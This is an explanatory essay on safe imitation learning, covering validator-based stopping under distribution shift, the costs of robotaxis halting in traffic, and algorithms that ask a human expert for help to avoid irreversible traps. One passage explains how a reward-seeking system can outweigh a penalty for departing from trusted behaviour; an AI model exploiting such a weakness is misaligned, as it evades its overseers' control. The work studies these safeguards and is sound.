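Completeness limits stops only in the training environment, because no useful limit can hold in every test environment. If everything in the new city is unfamiliar, stopping on every trip may be right. For single decisions, Goldwasser and colleagues show that the stopping rate in the test environment is at most the rate in training plus the total variation distance between the two environments, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between them. If the rate is 5 per cent in training and the distance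 is 0.25, the robot stops in at most 30 per cent of test cases. For whole trips, Goel and colleagues need another term in the bound, because the learned policy's own actions can take it somewhere unfamiliar.

### Validator policies

Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, is simplest for deterministic policies:

1. Keep every candidate policy that matches all the operator's recorded actions in the training environment.
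2. Choose any one of them as the base policy, which will drive.
3. Use the test recordings to choose a small set of the others as validators.
4. At each step, compare the validators' actions with the base policy's. If any of them differs, stop before acting.

Each validator is a possible explanation of the operator's behaviour. The validators never act themselves, and the base policy keeps acting as long as they all agree with it.

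The danger is a late stop, in which the base policy departs from what the operator would do before any validator objects. Let p_late be the probability of this on a test trip. The engineers have recordings only of her trips, not of the learned policy's, but here this causes no trouble. Until the base policy first takes an action she wouldn't take, the two have made the same choices in the same environment, so they reach the same states with the same probabilities. Late stops are therefore equally likely on her trips and on the base policy's own. Without a late stop, the costs before stopping are identical, and with one they differ by at most C_max, so

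stopped regret ≤ p_late · C_max.

### Why about 1/ρ validators are enough

If the engineers knew the operator's full policy, they could use it as the only validator. They know only that it is one of the policies that fit the training data, so the validators have to work for all of those policies. Using every such policy as a validator would prevent late stops, but the robot might stop constantly in the training city.

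Let ρ be the largest share of test trips on which the engineers will accept a late stop. Goel and colleagues prove that sets of K validators are enough to meet this limit, where K is 1/ρ rounded up. They first assume that the operator's policy is drawn at random from the candidates with known probabilities. The engineers draw K validators independently with the same probabilities. The K + 1 draws are exchangeable, like the calibration cases in conformal prediction, so each is equally likely to be the operator's.

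If ρ = 0.25, then K = 4. On one recorded trip, the five policies drawn might first disagree with the base policy at steps 12, 30, 30, 45 and never. The stop is late only if the operator's policy is the one that disagrees at step 12, and the chance of that is 1 in 5. If two policies had tied at step 12, the stop could not have been late. In general, at most one of the K + 1 policies can be strictly first, so the chance of a late stop is at most 1/(K + 1), which is less than ρ. This bound holds for every recorded trip, so it also holds for the average over all of them.

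In reality there are no known odds, but von Neumann's minimax theorem, a standard result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, removes the need for them. If the engineers have a good enough reply to every set of odds, they also have a single random way of choosing validators that is equally good against every candidate. The operator's policy is one of those candidates, so the bound holds for her too.

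K does not depend on the length of the trip or on the number of states or candidates. The simpler argument used for Rejectron, Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm for single decisions, would give a bound that grows with the length of the trip. Rejectron adds classifiers one at a time, and each must newly reject more than a share ε of the test examples, so it can add at most 1/ε classifiers. On a trip, a new validator may do no more than move an existing stop earlier. This can happen up to H times on the same trip, so the same argument would allow up to H/ρ validators.

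SeqRejectron finds the random choice by playing the game repeatedly. One player puts more weight on candidates that the most recent validator sets caught too late, and the other draws new validators using those weights. The result is good on average, but any one set drawn from it may be poor, so the algorithm draws several sets and uses all their validators together. If the average rate of late stops is η/2, the rate for a single set has at most an even chance of exceeding η, so the chance that the rates for seven sets all exceed η is at most 1 in 128.

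### How many recordings it takes

Let B be the number of candidate policies, δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and K_all the total number of validators. K_all is log₂(5/δ) times 2/η, with both factors rounded up. Define

Z = (K_all + 1) ln B + ln(5/δ).

Leaving out a small error from the computation, Goel and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

chance of a stop in training ≤ 2Z/m,

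stopped regret ≤ C_max · (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n).

With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.04, there are 350 validators and Z is about 4,850. With 470,000 recorded trips from each environment, the robot would stop on at most about 2 per cent of trips in the training city, and its stopped regret in the new city would be at most a tenth of C_max.

Li and Zhang's bound for copying a deterministic expert in an unchanged environment reaches a tenth of the maximum with about 140 recordings. Some of this gap comes from constants in the proofs, but most of it comes from how fast the number of recordings grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. The number grows as 1/ε when the environment stays the same and as 1/ε² when it changes, so halving the error after a change takes four times as many recordings. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this faster growth is unavoidable even for single decisions.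 In SeqRejectron, the faster growth arises because the number of validators grows as 1/ε, and each one adds ln B to Z.

Checking each step as a separate problem would require far more recordings. If the total error over H steps has to stay below ε, each step is allowed only ε/H. At the 1/ε² rate, this multiplies the number of recordings by H², or 10,000 for a trip of 100 steps. SeqRejectron avoids this increase because its proof treats each trip as a single case. The length of the trip still matters if longer trips can lead to larger losses, or if the policy has separate settings for each step, which makes ln B grow with H. An advantage of separate checks is that standard learning methods can carry them out. For whole trips, the known efficient version of SeqRejectron has to solve a less common kind of problem, finding a policy that disagrees with the base policy at least once in each of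 many trip segments.

The engineers need the test recordings before the robot starts work, regardless of how many they use. A company could collect them before a planned expansion into another city, but nobody can collect them before an unexpected flood or power cut.

Small validator sets worked well in Goel and colleagues' experiments. On a simulated pendulum, they fitted 100 neural networks to 30 expert episodes and kept the 8 to 80 per run that reproduced every recorded action. A single validator, selected by solving the game, removed 96 per cent of the loss that stopping could have prevented. The choice of validator mattered more than the number. When only one or three networks were available to select from, 51 to 69 per cent of that loss remained. In Freeway, a video game about crossing a busy road, the method removed 68 to 94 per cent of the preventable loss, and did worst when the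 traffic speed was closest to that in training.

These experiments depart from the theory in some ways. The pendulum system stopped only after several disagreements, and the researchers set the limit so that it stopped in about 2 per cent of training episodes. In six of the eight runs on the game Space Invaders, none of the 25 candidate networks met the theorem's condition for fitting the recordings, and the researchers used all 25 anyway.

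### Experts who act at random

If the operator sometimes varies her actions, a single difference between two policies proves little. Goel and colleagues instead add up small differences over the trip. Their measure at each step is the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' action probabilities p and q,

d²(p, q) = 1 − Σ_a √(p(a) q(a)),

which is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action. Suppose one policy turns left half the time and another does so 60 per cent of the time. The distance is only about 0.005 per step, but with a threshold of 0.5 the robot would stop at the 99th such step.

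The guarantee now needs more data. For both the stopping rate and the stopped regret (as a share of C_max) to be about ε, the number of labelled trips must grow as 1/ε⁴, while the number of state-only trips still grows as 1/ε². Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as many labelled trips.

Goel and colleagues also prove that any method that runs one of the candidate policies needs labelled data that grows at least as fast as 1/ε³. In their worst case, each trip has only one decision. The test environment consists of states that make up about 2ε of the training environment. In each of these states the expert slightly prefers one of two actions, choosing it with probability 1/2 + 4ε, and choosing the other loses a point. If the robot stopped in all these states, it would stop in about 2ε of training cases, twice the permitted rate. It therefore has to act in about half of them, and needs to know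 which action the expert prefers.

With ε = 0.01, the expert chooses her preferred action 54 per cent of the time. Reliably distinguishing 54 per cent from 46 per cent takes about 600 observations. If there are ten such states and each comes up once in 500 training trips, the engineers need about 300,000 labelled trips. One factor of 1/ε comes from how rare the states are, and the other two come from how slight the preference is. When the expert's random choices strongly affect the cost, it is not known whether the true requirement grows as 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴.

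### When no candidate matches the expert

A human operator is unlikely to match any candidate policy exactly. Each candidate has some probability of departing from the operator at least once on a trip, taken in whichever environment makes it higher. The mismatch, Δ, is the lowest of these probabilities among the candidates. A policy that differs from the operator on one step in 10,000 departs from her on about 1 per cent of 100-step trips.

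SeqRejectron in its original form could now discard every candidate, because none may fit all the recordings. For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues replace the strict requirement with a penalty of weight Λ for disagreeing with the training data. With unlimited recordings and K validators, the bounds become

chance of a stop in training ≤ (K + 1)Δ + 1/Λ,

stopped regret ≤ C_max · (Δ + ΛΔ + 1/K).

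Using more validators means missing fewer late stops, but each validator that differs slightly from the operator also causes needless stops. With Δ = 0.01, setting K and Λ to 10 guarantees a stopping rate of at most 21 per cent and regret of at most 21 per cent of C_max. So a candidate that matches the operator on 99 trips in 100 gives quite a weak guarantee, however much data the engineers collect. The best balance between missed late stops and needless stops leaves an error that shrinks only as the square root of Δ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an error of this order is unavoidable for single decisions.

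The same method applies when the two sets of recordings come from different drivers, such as a test pilot in a simulator and members of the public with dashcams. A single candidate then has to match the pilot in the simulator and the public on the road, and regret is measured against the public's driving.

### What happens after the stop

Stopped regret leaves out every cost after the stop, including that of an order that never arrives.

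Suppose instead that the expert takes over as soon as a validator disagrees. Goel and colleagues define switched regret as the extra cost of the whole trip compared with the expert driving throughout. For a deterministic expert, the earlier argument still applies. Unless the stop is late, the robot is exactly where she would have been, so the trip costs the same as if she had driven all of it. Switched regret is therefore also at most p_late · C_max. She also has practice in these states, because she reaches them on her own trips. For experts who act at random, Goel and colleagues prove a separate bound on switched regret, which needs no more labelled data than the one on stopped regret and can need less. The amount of data can grow as slowly as 1/ε³ if the expert's random choices hardly affect the cost.

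But a real car usually has to come to a standstill before anyone can take over. The operator may drive through a certain junction every day without ever having been stationary in the middle of it. Let α be the share of test trips on which the car stops, and D the average extra cost per stop compared with an immediate takeover. Then

whole-task regret ≤ p_late · C_max + αD.

SeqRejectron controls the first term. The second depends on where the car stops and who can move it.

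Suppose a trip driven by the operator incurs an average penalty of 4 points, 2 before an icy junction and 2 after it. The learned policy drives exactly as she would until a validator disagrees with it at the junction and the car stops. If the car stops safely at the roadside and she takes over ten minutes later, the delay adds 1 point. If it stops in a traffic lane for ten minutes, the delay still adds 1 point, and holding up the traffic behind it adds 2 more. There is also a 1 in 20 chance that another car hits it, with a penalty of 100 points, which adds 5 on average.

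| | Cost before the stop | Cost after the stop | Stopped regret | Whole-task regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator takes over at once | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Car waits at the roadside | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Car waits in a traffic lane | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

If the car stops on 30 per cent of trips in the new city, waiting at the roadside adds an average of 0.3 points per trip and waiting in a lane adds 2.4, although the system is equally sound in both cases.

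Goel and colleagues illustrate their idea with a car that meets a blizzard and safely pulls over. But pulling over takes several more actions on ice, where the validators disagree about how to drive, and the theorem does not cover those actions. A separate controller would have to pull the car over, and the car would have to be in that controller's recoverable set when the validators disagree.

Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions during the San Francisco power cut, and other drivers had to swerve around them. On 31 March 2026, what police in the Chinese city of Wuhan called a system failure affected at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Many cars stopped in the middle of roads. The doors opened, but GDN Online reported that some passengers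 hesitated to get out because of heavy traffic. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes passengers stranded for hours and online videos of stopped cars being hit from behind. Police reported no injuries. A technical failure is different from a deliberate stop by a validator, but a car stopped in a traffic lane causes the same problems in both cases.

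A change of environment can also affect a whole fleet at once, raising α when help is scarce. The San Francisco outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and remote operators can't take over cars without a connection. Tow truck operators spent hours removing Waymo's cars. Axios adds that in an earthquake or fire, hundreds of stationary robotaxis could block the emergency services. The cost of each stop therefore rises with the number of cars that have stopped, so a D measured from isolated stops would be too low.

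Waymo's response to the outage affected both α and D. Sending the cars to park got them out of traffic, which reduced the harm from each stop. The company later began giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively, which should mean fewer stops.

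## Learning during deployment when mistakes are permanent

Selective imitation needs recordings from the new city before the robot starts work there. The robot could instead learn on the job, asking the operator when it is unsure, remembering her answers and gradually asking less. But it would then make its beginner's mistakes on real streets, where it can't restart after driving into a canal as it could in a simulator.

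### Heaven or Hell

Suppose the robot's first choice is between two unmarked ramps. One leads to streets where it earns 1 point per step for as long as it runs. The other leads into the canal, where it earns nothing. In a second city, the ramps are the other way round. The robot has the same information in both cities when it chooses, so if it takes the left ramp with probability p, it ends up in the canal with probability p in one city and 1 − p in the other. One of these is at least 1/2, so in at least one city it loses, on average, about half or more of the points it could have earned, and nothing it learns later can recover them. Staying where it is doesn't help either, because it then earns nothing in both cities.

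In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the Heaven or Hell problem. Kosoy uses a nearly identical pair of environments and calls the canal a trap, meaning a state after which total loss grows in proportion to time, however well the agent acts. A trap lies outside every expert's recoverable set.

Most learning theory rules out traps by assuming either that every state is reachable from every other or that the environment resets after each episode. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees for broad classes of trap-free environments keep trying actions at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

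Some researchers allow traps but change what regret measures. They compare the agent's actions with better ones in the states that the agent itself has reached. Once the robot is in the canal, the operator couldn't earn anything there either, so this measure records no further loss. Over 1,000 steps it would show a regret of about 1 point, when the operator starting from the ramps would have earned about 1,000 points more. Plaut and colleagues instead let the expert and the agent each make their own trip from the same start, and compare the totals. (The performance difference lemma doesn't excuse the disaster, because the expert advantage of taking the wrong ramp includes everything lost afterwards.)

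If an operator is on call, the robot only needs to ask her once, at the ramps. But it doesn't know in advance which choices are like the one at the ramps, and if it asked about every choice, she would be doing all the driving.

### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

Kosoy's advisor has to meet two conditions. She never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run return, so she never enters a trap. And in every state, with probability above some ε, she takes an action that is best in the long run. She doesn't have to be skilled to meet these conditions. In an environment with three actions and no traps, an advisor who chooses uniformly at random meets both for any ε below 1/3.

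The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses. Each describes both how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. At first they are all equally likely, and the agent updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. It works in intervals of fixed length:

1. At the start of an interval, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
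2. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on the list gives the advisor some chance of taking that action there. If so, it acts. If any hypothesis gives her no chance of doing so, it delegates the step to her.
3. It updates its beliefs and drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it was following, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates when no action passes.

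The check works because the advisor never enters traps, so any action she might take avoids them. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, any action that passes the check is one she might take. Under one hypothesis, she always goes left at the ramps, and under the other, she always goes right. Neither ramp passes, so the agent delegates to her. When she goes left, that rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent can take the left ramp by itself from then on.

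Delegations become rare because each one reduces the agent's uncertainty. The agent delegates only when the hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice reduces that uncertainty by at least order ηε. The initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is of order ln N/(ηε). A smaller η means more delegations, but a larger η makes the agent more likely to drop the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most η(N − 1).

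Balancing the two gives an average regret per step of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) and a number of delegations of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon 1/(1 − γ) becomes 16 times longer, the bound on average regret halves and the number of delegations doubles. Designers have to fix the horizon beforehand because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

Kosoy measures this regret against the best possible policy, so the agent can eventually far outperform its advisor. Suppose three safe routes earn 1, 0.5 and 0 points per step, and the advisor picks among them at random. A system that always delegated would average 0.5. Kosoy's agent uses the advisor's choices to learn which routes are safe and its own observations to learn which is best, so its average approaches 1.

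The constants in the bound are large, partly because it grows as N^(3/2). Even if we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1, guaranteeing an average loss below 0.1 takes a horizon of about 600 billion steps with ten hypotheses (very few for a city), three actions, ε = 0.1, and recoverable mistakes that each lose about one step's reward.

The condition on traps is also stricter than it looks, because an operator who steers into the canal even once in a million steps violates it. A hypothesis that describes her accurately then gives steering into the canal a small but positive probability. Any positive probability passes the check, so the agent could treat the canal as safe.

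### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, aim only to imitate the expert, not to outperform her, which lets them assume much less. The environment can be anything, and the expert can act partly at random and take the whole past into account. The list of possible expert models can be countably infinite, such as a list of every program that computes a policy.

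The imitator assigns a probability to each model of the expert and updates these probabilities only when the expert acts. At each step, it keeps the plausible models and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to that action. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the expert with the remaining probability.

Suppose two models of the operator are plausible at a junction.

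| | Left | Straight | Right | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| Imitator's own choice | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Final result if A is correct | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | – |

The imitator never turns right by itself, because under model B the operator wouldn't. If model A is correct, the operator still turns right in a tenth of the queries, which gives the 0.03 in the last row.

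A parameter α determines which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. If model A has probability 0.9 and model B has 0.1, the imitator keeps B when α is 0.05, but when α is 0.2 it drops B, copies A and never asks the expert for help.

Let w be the probability that the imitator gives to the true model at the start. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α has to be much smaller than w. They also bound the queries. If θ_t is the probability of a query at step t, then

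E[Σ_t θ_t³] ≤ s, where s = |A|(24/w + 12)/α³

and |A| is the number of actions. An infinite sum of cubes can stay finite only if the query probability tends towards zero. The total number of queries can still grow without limit. A probability of 1/√t at step t, for example, gives a finite sum of cubes but about 2,000 queries in the first million steps.

### Events that the expert would make unlikely

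Cohen and colleagues' last theorem concerns disasters. Let B be any event that may happen in the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the expert acted throughout. Let P be the probability that B happens with the imitator running and that the true model stays plausible throughout. If the environment and the expert respond in the same way whoever chose the earlier actions, then

P ≤ t²s / [ln(t²s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3)))]³.

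The bound tends to zero as p does, but extremely slowly, because p appears only inside logarithms. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated travel agency.

The expert in the simulation recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she decides whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star, and says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature. Three clients and four features give 12 probabilities, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of her. A client leaves once the recommendations are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the correct one, so a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves the first time a recommendation lacks one.

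With α = 10^(−14), the imitator made about 487 queries in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs with different random numbers, and no client ever left. Only about three in eight steps included a request, so it made queries on roughly 4 per cent of requests. At step 1,000 of one run, the plausible models gave one recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44. The imitator was cautious, as the rule intends, and used the lowest, 0.11.

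The theorems don't explain this success. Here s is about 2 × 10^50, so the limit on queries is useless. The bound on unlikely events falls below 1 only if p is less than about e^(−6 × 10^19), which is far too small to be relevant to a travel agency.

The rule itself implies a simpler limit. While the true model is plausible, the imitator's own probability for an action is never higher than the expert's, and a possible query adds at most the expert's probability again. So at each step, any action is at most twice as likely as it would be under the expert. Over ten steps, an event's probability can rise from one in a billion under the expert to about one in a million, plus α/w for the chance that the true model drops out. Over thousands of steps, the repeated doubling makes this limit useless too, except for events that the expert would never cause. Doubling leaves their probability at zero,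 so the probability of such an event is at most α/w, however long the imitator runs. In the travel agency, that is about five in a billion.

All of this requires the true expert to be on the list of models. In the simulation she was there by construction, but a human operator is unlikely to match any model exactly, just as in selective imitation. If every model on the list would drive through a glass bus shelter and the operator wouldn't, the imitator drives through it without asking because the models agree. Cohen and colleagues name this assumption and the choice of α as the main weaknesses of their results. They suggest that a model close enough to the expert might be sufficient, but they don't prove it.

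### How many wrong models there might be

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised another objection in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post in which Cohen, writing as michaelcohen (2021), announced the method. Suppose there are N equally likely models, only one of them true, and about N decisions to make. On one decision, all the wrong models predict the same disastrous action. On each of the others, a single wrong model predicts the wrong action and the rest predict the right one. Every decision therefore has one model disagreeing with all the others, and the imitator can't tell whether that model is the true one. It has to query the expert every time, and each answer rules out only one model, except on the decision where the wrong models predict disaster. The number of queries therefore grows as 1/w, and Christiano thought w for a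 human was probably below 2^(−10^14).

Cohen agreed and added that the bound in the paper was worse than 1/w. But he thought the example was unrealistic, because ordinary observations would normally rule out a large share of the wrong models at once. The number of queries would then grow only with the logarithm of 1/w, at least at first.

Kosoy sketched a remedy for deterministic experts who choose between two actions. Suppose the dangerous models have a total initial probability of at most b, and the true model has at least δ. The system acts when the models favouring one action outweigh the rest by more than b, or when no remaining model favours the other action. Otherwise it asks the expert. At first each query removes about half of the remaining probability, and later each one removes at least one model, so the total number of queries is roughly log₂(1/b) + b/δ. With b = 0.001 and δ =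 0.000001, that is about 1,010 queries instead of a million. Christiano accepted the argument for such experts but thought b/δ might well be 2^100 or more, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure it.

Computation is a further obstacle. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, acknowledge that the imitator that asks for help is intractable and needs approximation, so they couldn't test it as they wished. They wanted it to replace the ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages over models, in a common setup where a system seeks reward but is penalized for straying from an imitator of trusted behaviour. In a situation nobody has seen before, an average over models has to leave some probability for actions that the trusted people would never take. If the imitator gives such an action a probability of 1 per cent, the usual penalty for taking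 it is only ln 100, or about 4.6, which a large reward can outweigh. The paper proves that near-maximal reward can remain available at a modest penalty however careful the people were. Under the minimum rule, one plausible model that excludes the action is enough to reduce its probability to zero and make the penalty infinite.

### Asking where nothing similar has come up

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) describe an agent that asks the expert for help when its situation is unlike any in which the expert has already given the relevant answer. The agent does no Bayesian calculations.

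In this model, each action has some probability of avoiding disaster at that step, and the product of these probabilities over T steps is the chance of avoiding disaster throughout. The agent never observes the probabilities, only whether a disaster happened. The goal is for the agent's excess chance of disaster over the expert's to shrink to zero as T grows, along with the fraction of steps on which it queries the expert.

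This is impossible without further assumptions. In the proof, each situation is a random point between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The interval is divided into many short sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other becomes slightly dangerous towards the section's middle. Knowing which action is safe in one section gives no information about which is safe in the next.

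Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent makes 1,000 queries. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it acts wrongly on about 450,000 steps. If the probability of disaster changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a wrong action causes a disaster with a probability of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. These small risks add up, so the agent's chance of avoiding disaster is only about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 80,000, while the expert always avoids it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the worst-case gap between the expert's chance and the agent's approaches 1 for every algorithm whose queries grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, even if the algorithm knows all the situations in advance.

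The construction works because the expert's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive results therefore limit the class of policies the expert might follow. One measure of a class's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which its policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. Rules of the form "cross if the gap in the traffic is longer than x seconds" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule crosses in a short gap and waits in a longer one. The theorems require this dimension to be finite and the situations not to be too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the theorems require a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite. The agent also has to know the class, and the expert's policy has to belong to it.

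The other assumption is local generalization, which means that the expert's answer in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding disaster with action a in state s. Then for all states s and s′,

|μ(s, π_E(s)) − μ(s, π_E(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖,

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the states and L is a constant. The agent doesn't need to know L.

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a distance check. The learner proposes an action, and the agent finds the nearest state in which the check led it to ask the expert and the expert chose that same action. If that state is more than a distance r away, the agent asks the expert. Otherwise it carries out the proposal. The learner keeps the number of mistakes small, and a wrong proposal that passes the check adds at most Lr to the chance of disaster, because the expert chose the same action in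 a state no further than r away.

### From avoiding disaster to earning as much as the expert

An agent that avoids disaster may still earn no reward. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee to cover the agent's return in Markov decision processes with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. Its proof uses three reductions, each turning a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one.

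The first starts with a learner that receives the right answer after every step. Plaut and colleagues instead have it query at random steps, k out of T on average, and learn only from those. The bound on its mistakes is then T/k times the bound for a learner that receives the right answer after each of k steps.

The second reduction adds the distance check. If the learner makes at most M mistakes on average, the total added danger is at most LrM. The check also requires more queries, because the agent has to ask at enough points that every state is within r of one of them.

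The third shows that the same algorithm earns almost as much as the expert. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts. The first is what the expert's actions would earn in her own states minus what they would earn in the agent's states. The second is the loss from acting worse than she would in the agent's states. The second part doesn't count the loss from reaching states where even the expert would do badly, so most of the proof deals with the first. The agent never observes the danger, so its behaviour can't depend on it, and the limit on added danger holds for every function μ that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore define "disaster" as being outside any chosen set of states, so the agent is in every such set almost as often as the expert would be. If the added danger is at most ρ and rewards also satisfy local generalization, the regret is at most (T +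 1)ρ. A second version of the theorem doesn't require the condition on rewards.

For states described by n numbers, Plaut and colleagues set k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r to T^(−1/(n+1)). With n = 1 and a million steps, k is about 32,000 and r is 0.001. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 32 mistakes, each adding 0.001 to the danger. The total is about 0.03, which over a million steps allows a regret of about 32,000 points. Regret and queries both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), more slowly than T. The agent may still end up in a trap, but the probability of this shrinks as T grows.

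### The cost of more dimensions

The exponent (2n + 1)/(2n + 2) is 0.75 for n = 1 and approaches 1 as n grows. The table gives the number of queries in a million steps, ignoring constants, and how long the agent would have to run for the formula to give a query rate of one step in a hundred.

| Numbers describing a state | Queries in a million steps | Steps until 1 in 100 is a query |
|---|---|---|
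| 1 | 32,000 | 10^8 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10^44 |
| 100 | 934,000 | 10^404 |

This happens because the queries must cover the space of states. If queries are 0.1 apart, covering a line of length 1 takes about ten, a unit square about a hundred, and a ten-dimensional unit cube about ten billion. The regret bound has the same exponent and an extra factor of log T. For a million steps, that factor is about 14, and even with n = 1 the bound allows the agent to lose nearly half of the largest possible return. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as barely sublinear when n is large. They think recordings of the expert could help a lot, because the agent would no longer need to cover the whole space with queries.

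The similarity assumption is the other weak point. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. Plaut and colleagues say that if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good description of the two spots would place them far apart. The agent doesn't have to construct that description, but it does have to compute distances that match it. Camera images cause the same trouble here as in exact copying, because a glass shelter can look very similar to open pavement. Plaut and colleagues compare their requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and none of the run-time triggers comes close to that. The algorithm also has to replace the policy class with a finite set of representative policies, which takes a lot of computation.

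The three approaches ask for different things and promise different things in return.

| | Kosoy | Cohen, Hutter and Nanda | Plaut and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Never enters a trap; takes a best action with probability above ε | May act at random and change over time | Always acts the same way in the same state; need not be good |
| Policy class | Finite list of hypotheses about expert and environment | Countable list of expert models with initial probabilities | Known class of limited complexity |
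| Comparison | Best possible policy | Probabilities of events under the expert | Expert's return on her own trip |
| Queries | Order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) | Probability of asking tends to zero | Order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

Over a million steps, Kosoy's rate gives about 32 queries before constants, a thousandth of the figure for Plaut and colleagues at n = 1. With the ten hypotheses from the earlier example, the constants raise it to about 13,000. Kosoy's agent needs few queries because one answer can eliminate a hypothesis about the whole city, whereas an answer in the distance-based method is useful only near where the agent asked.

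### When nobody is available to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the expert with a known safe action. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either commits to running a policy it already has or abstains and earns exactly 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations, and committing is known to earn a positive reward in one familiar situation. The agent always has an action it knows to be harmless, unlike in the Heaven or Hell problem.

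Even so, the agent can't simply try things out. If situations can be so unusual that their average distance from the familiar one is infinite, there is an environment in which any algorithm that always commits on its first step has infinite expected regret. An agent that is too cautious can also do badly. Suppose every situation lies at a distance of T from the familiar one, with T = 1,000 and L = 1. In one possible environment committing always earns 1 point, and in another it loses 999. The agent can find out which environment it is in only by committing once, and it may then lose almost as much as 1,000 good steps would earn. If it never commits, it may miss all 1,000 points, so no algorithm does well in both environments.

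Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only within a certain distance of the familiar situation, and stops committing where its results already show that committing does harm. The distance grows with the planned number of steps. If the situations are independent draws from any fixed distribution, the average regret tends to zero, though the bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

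The result depends on abstaining being harmless in every situation. Abstaining is harmless when a robot at the depot turns down an order it doesn't recognise, but not when a robot stops in traffic.
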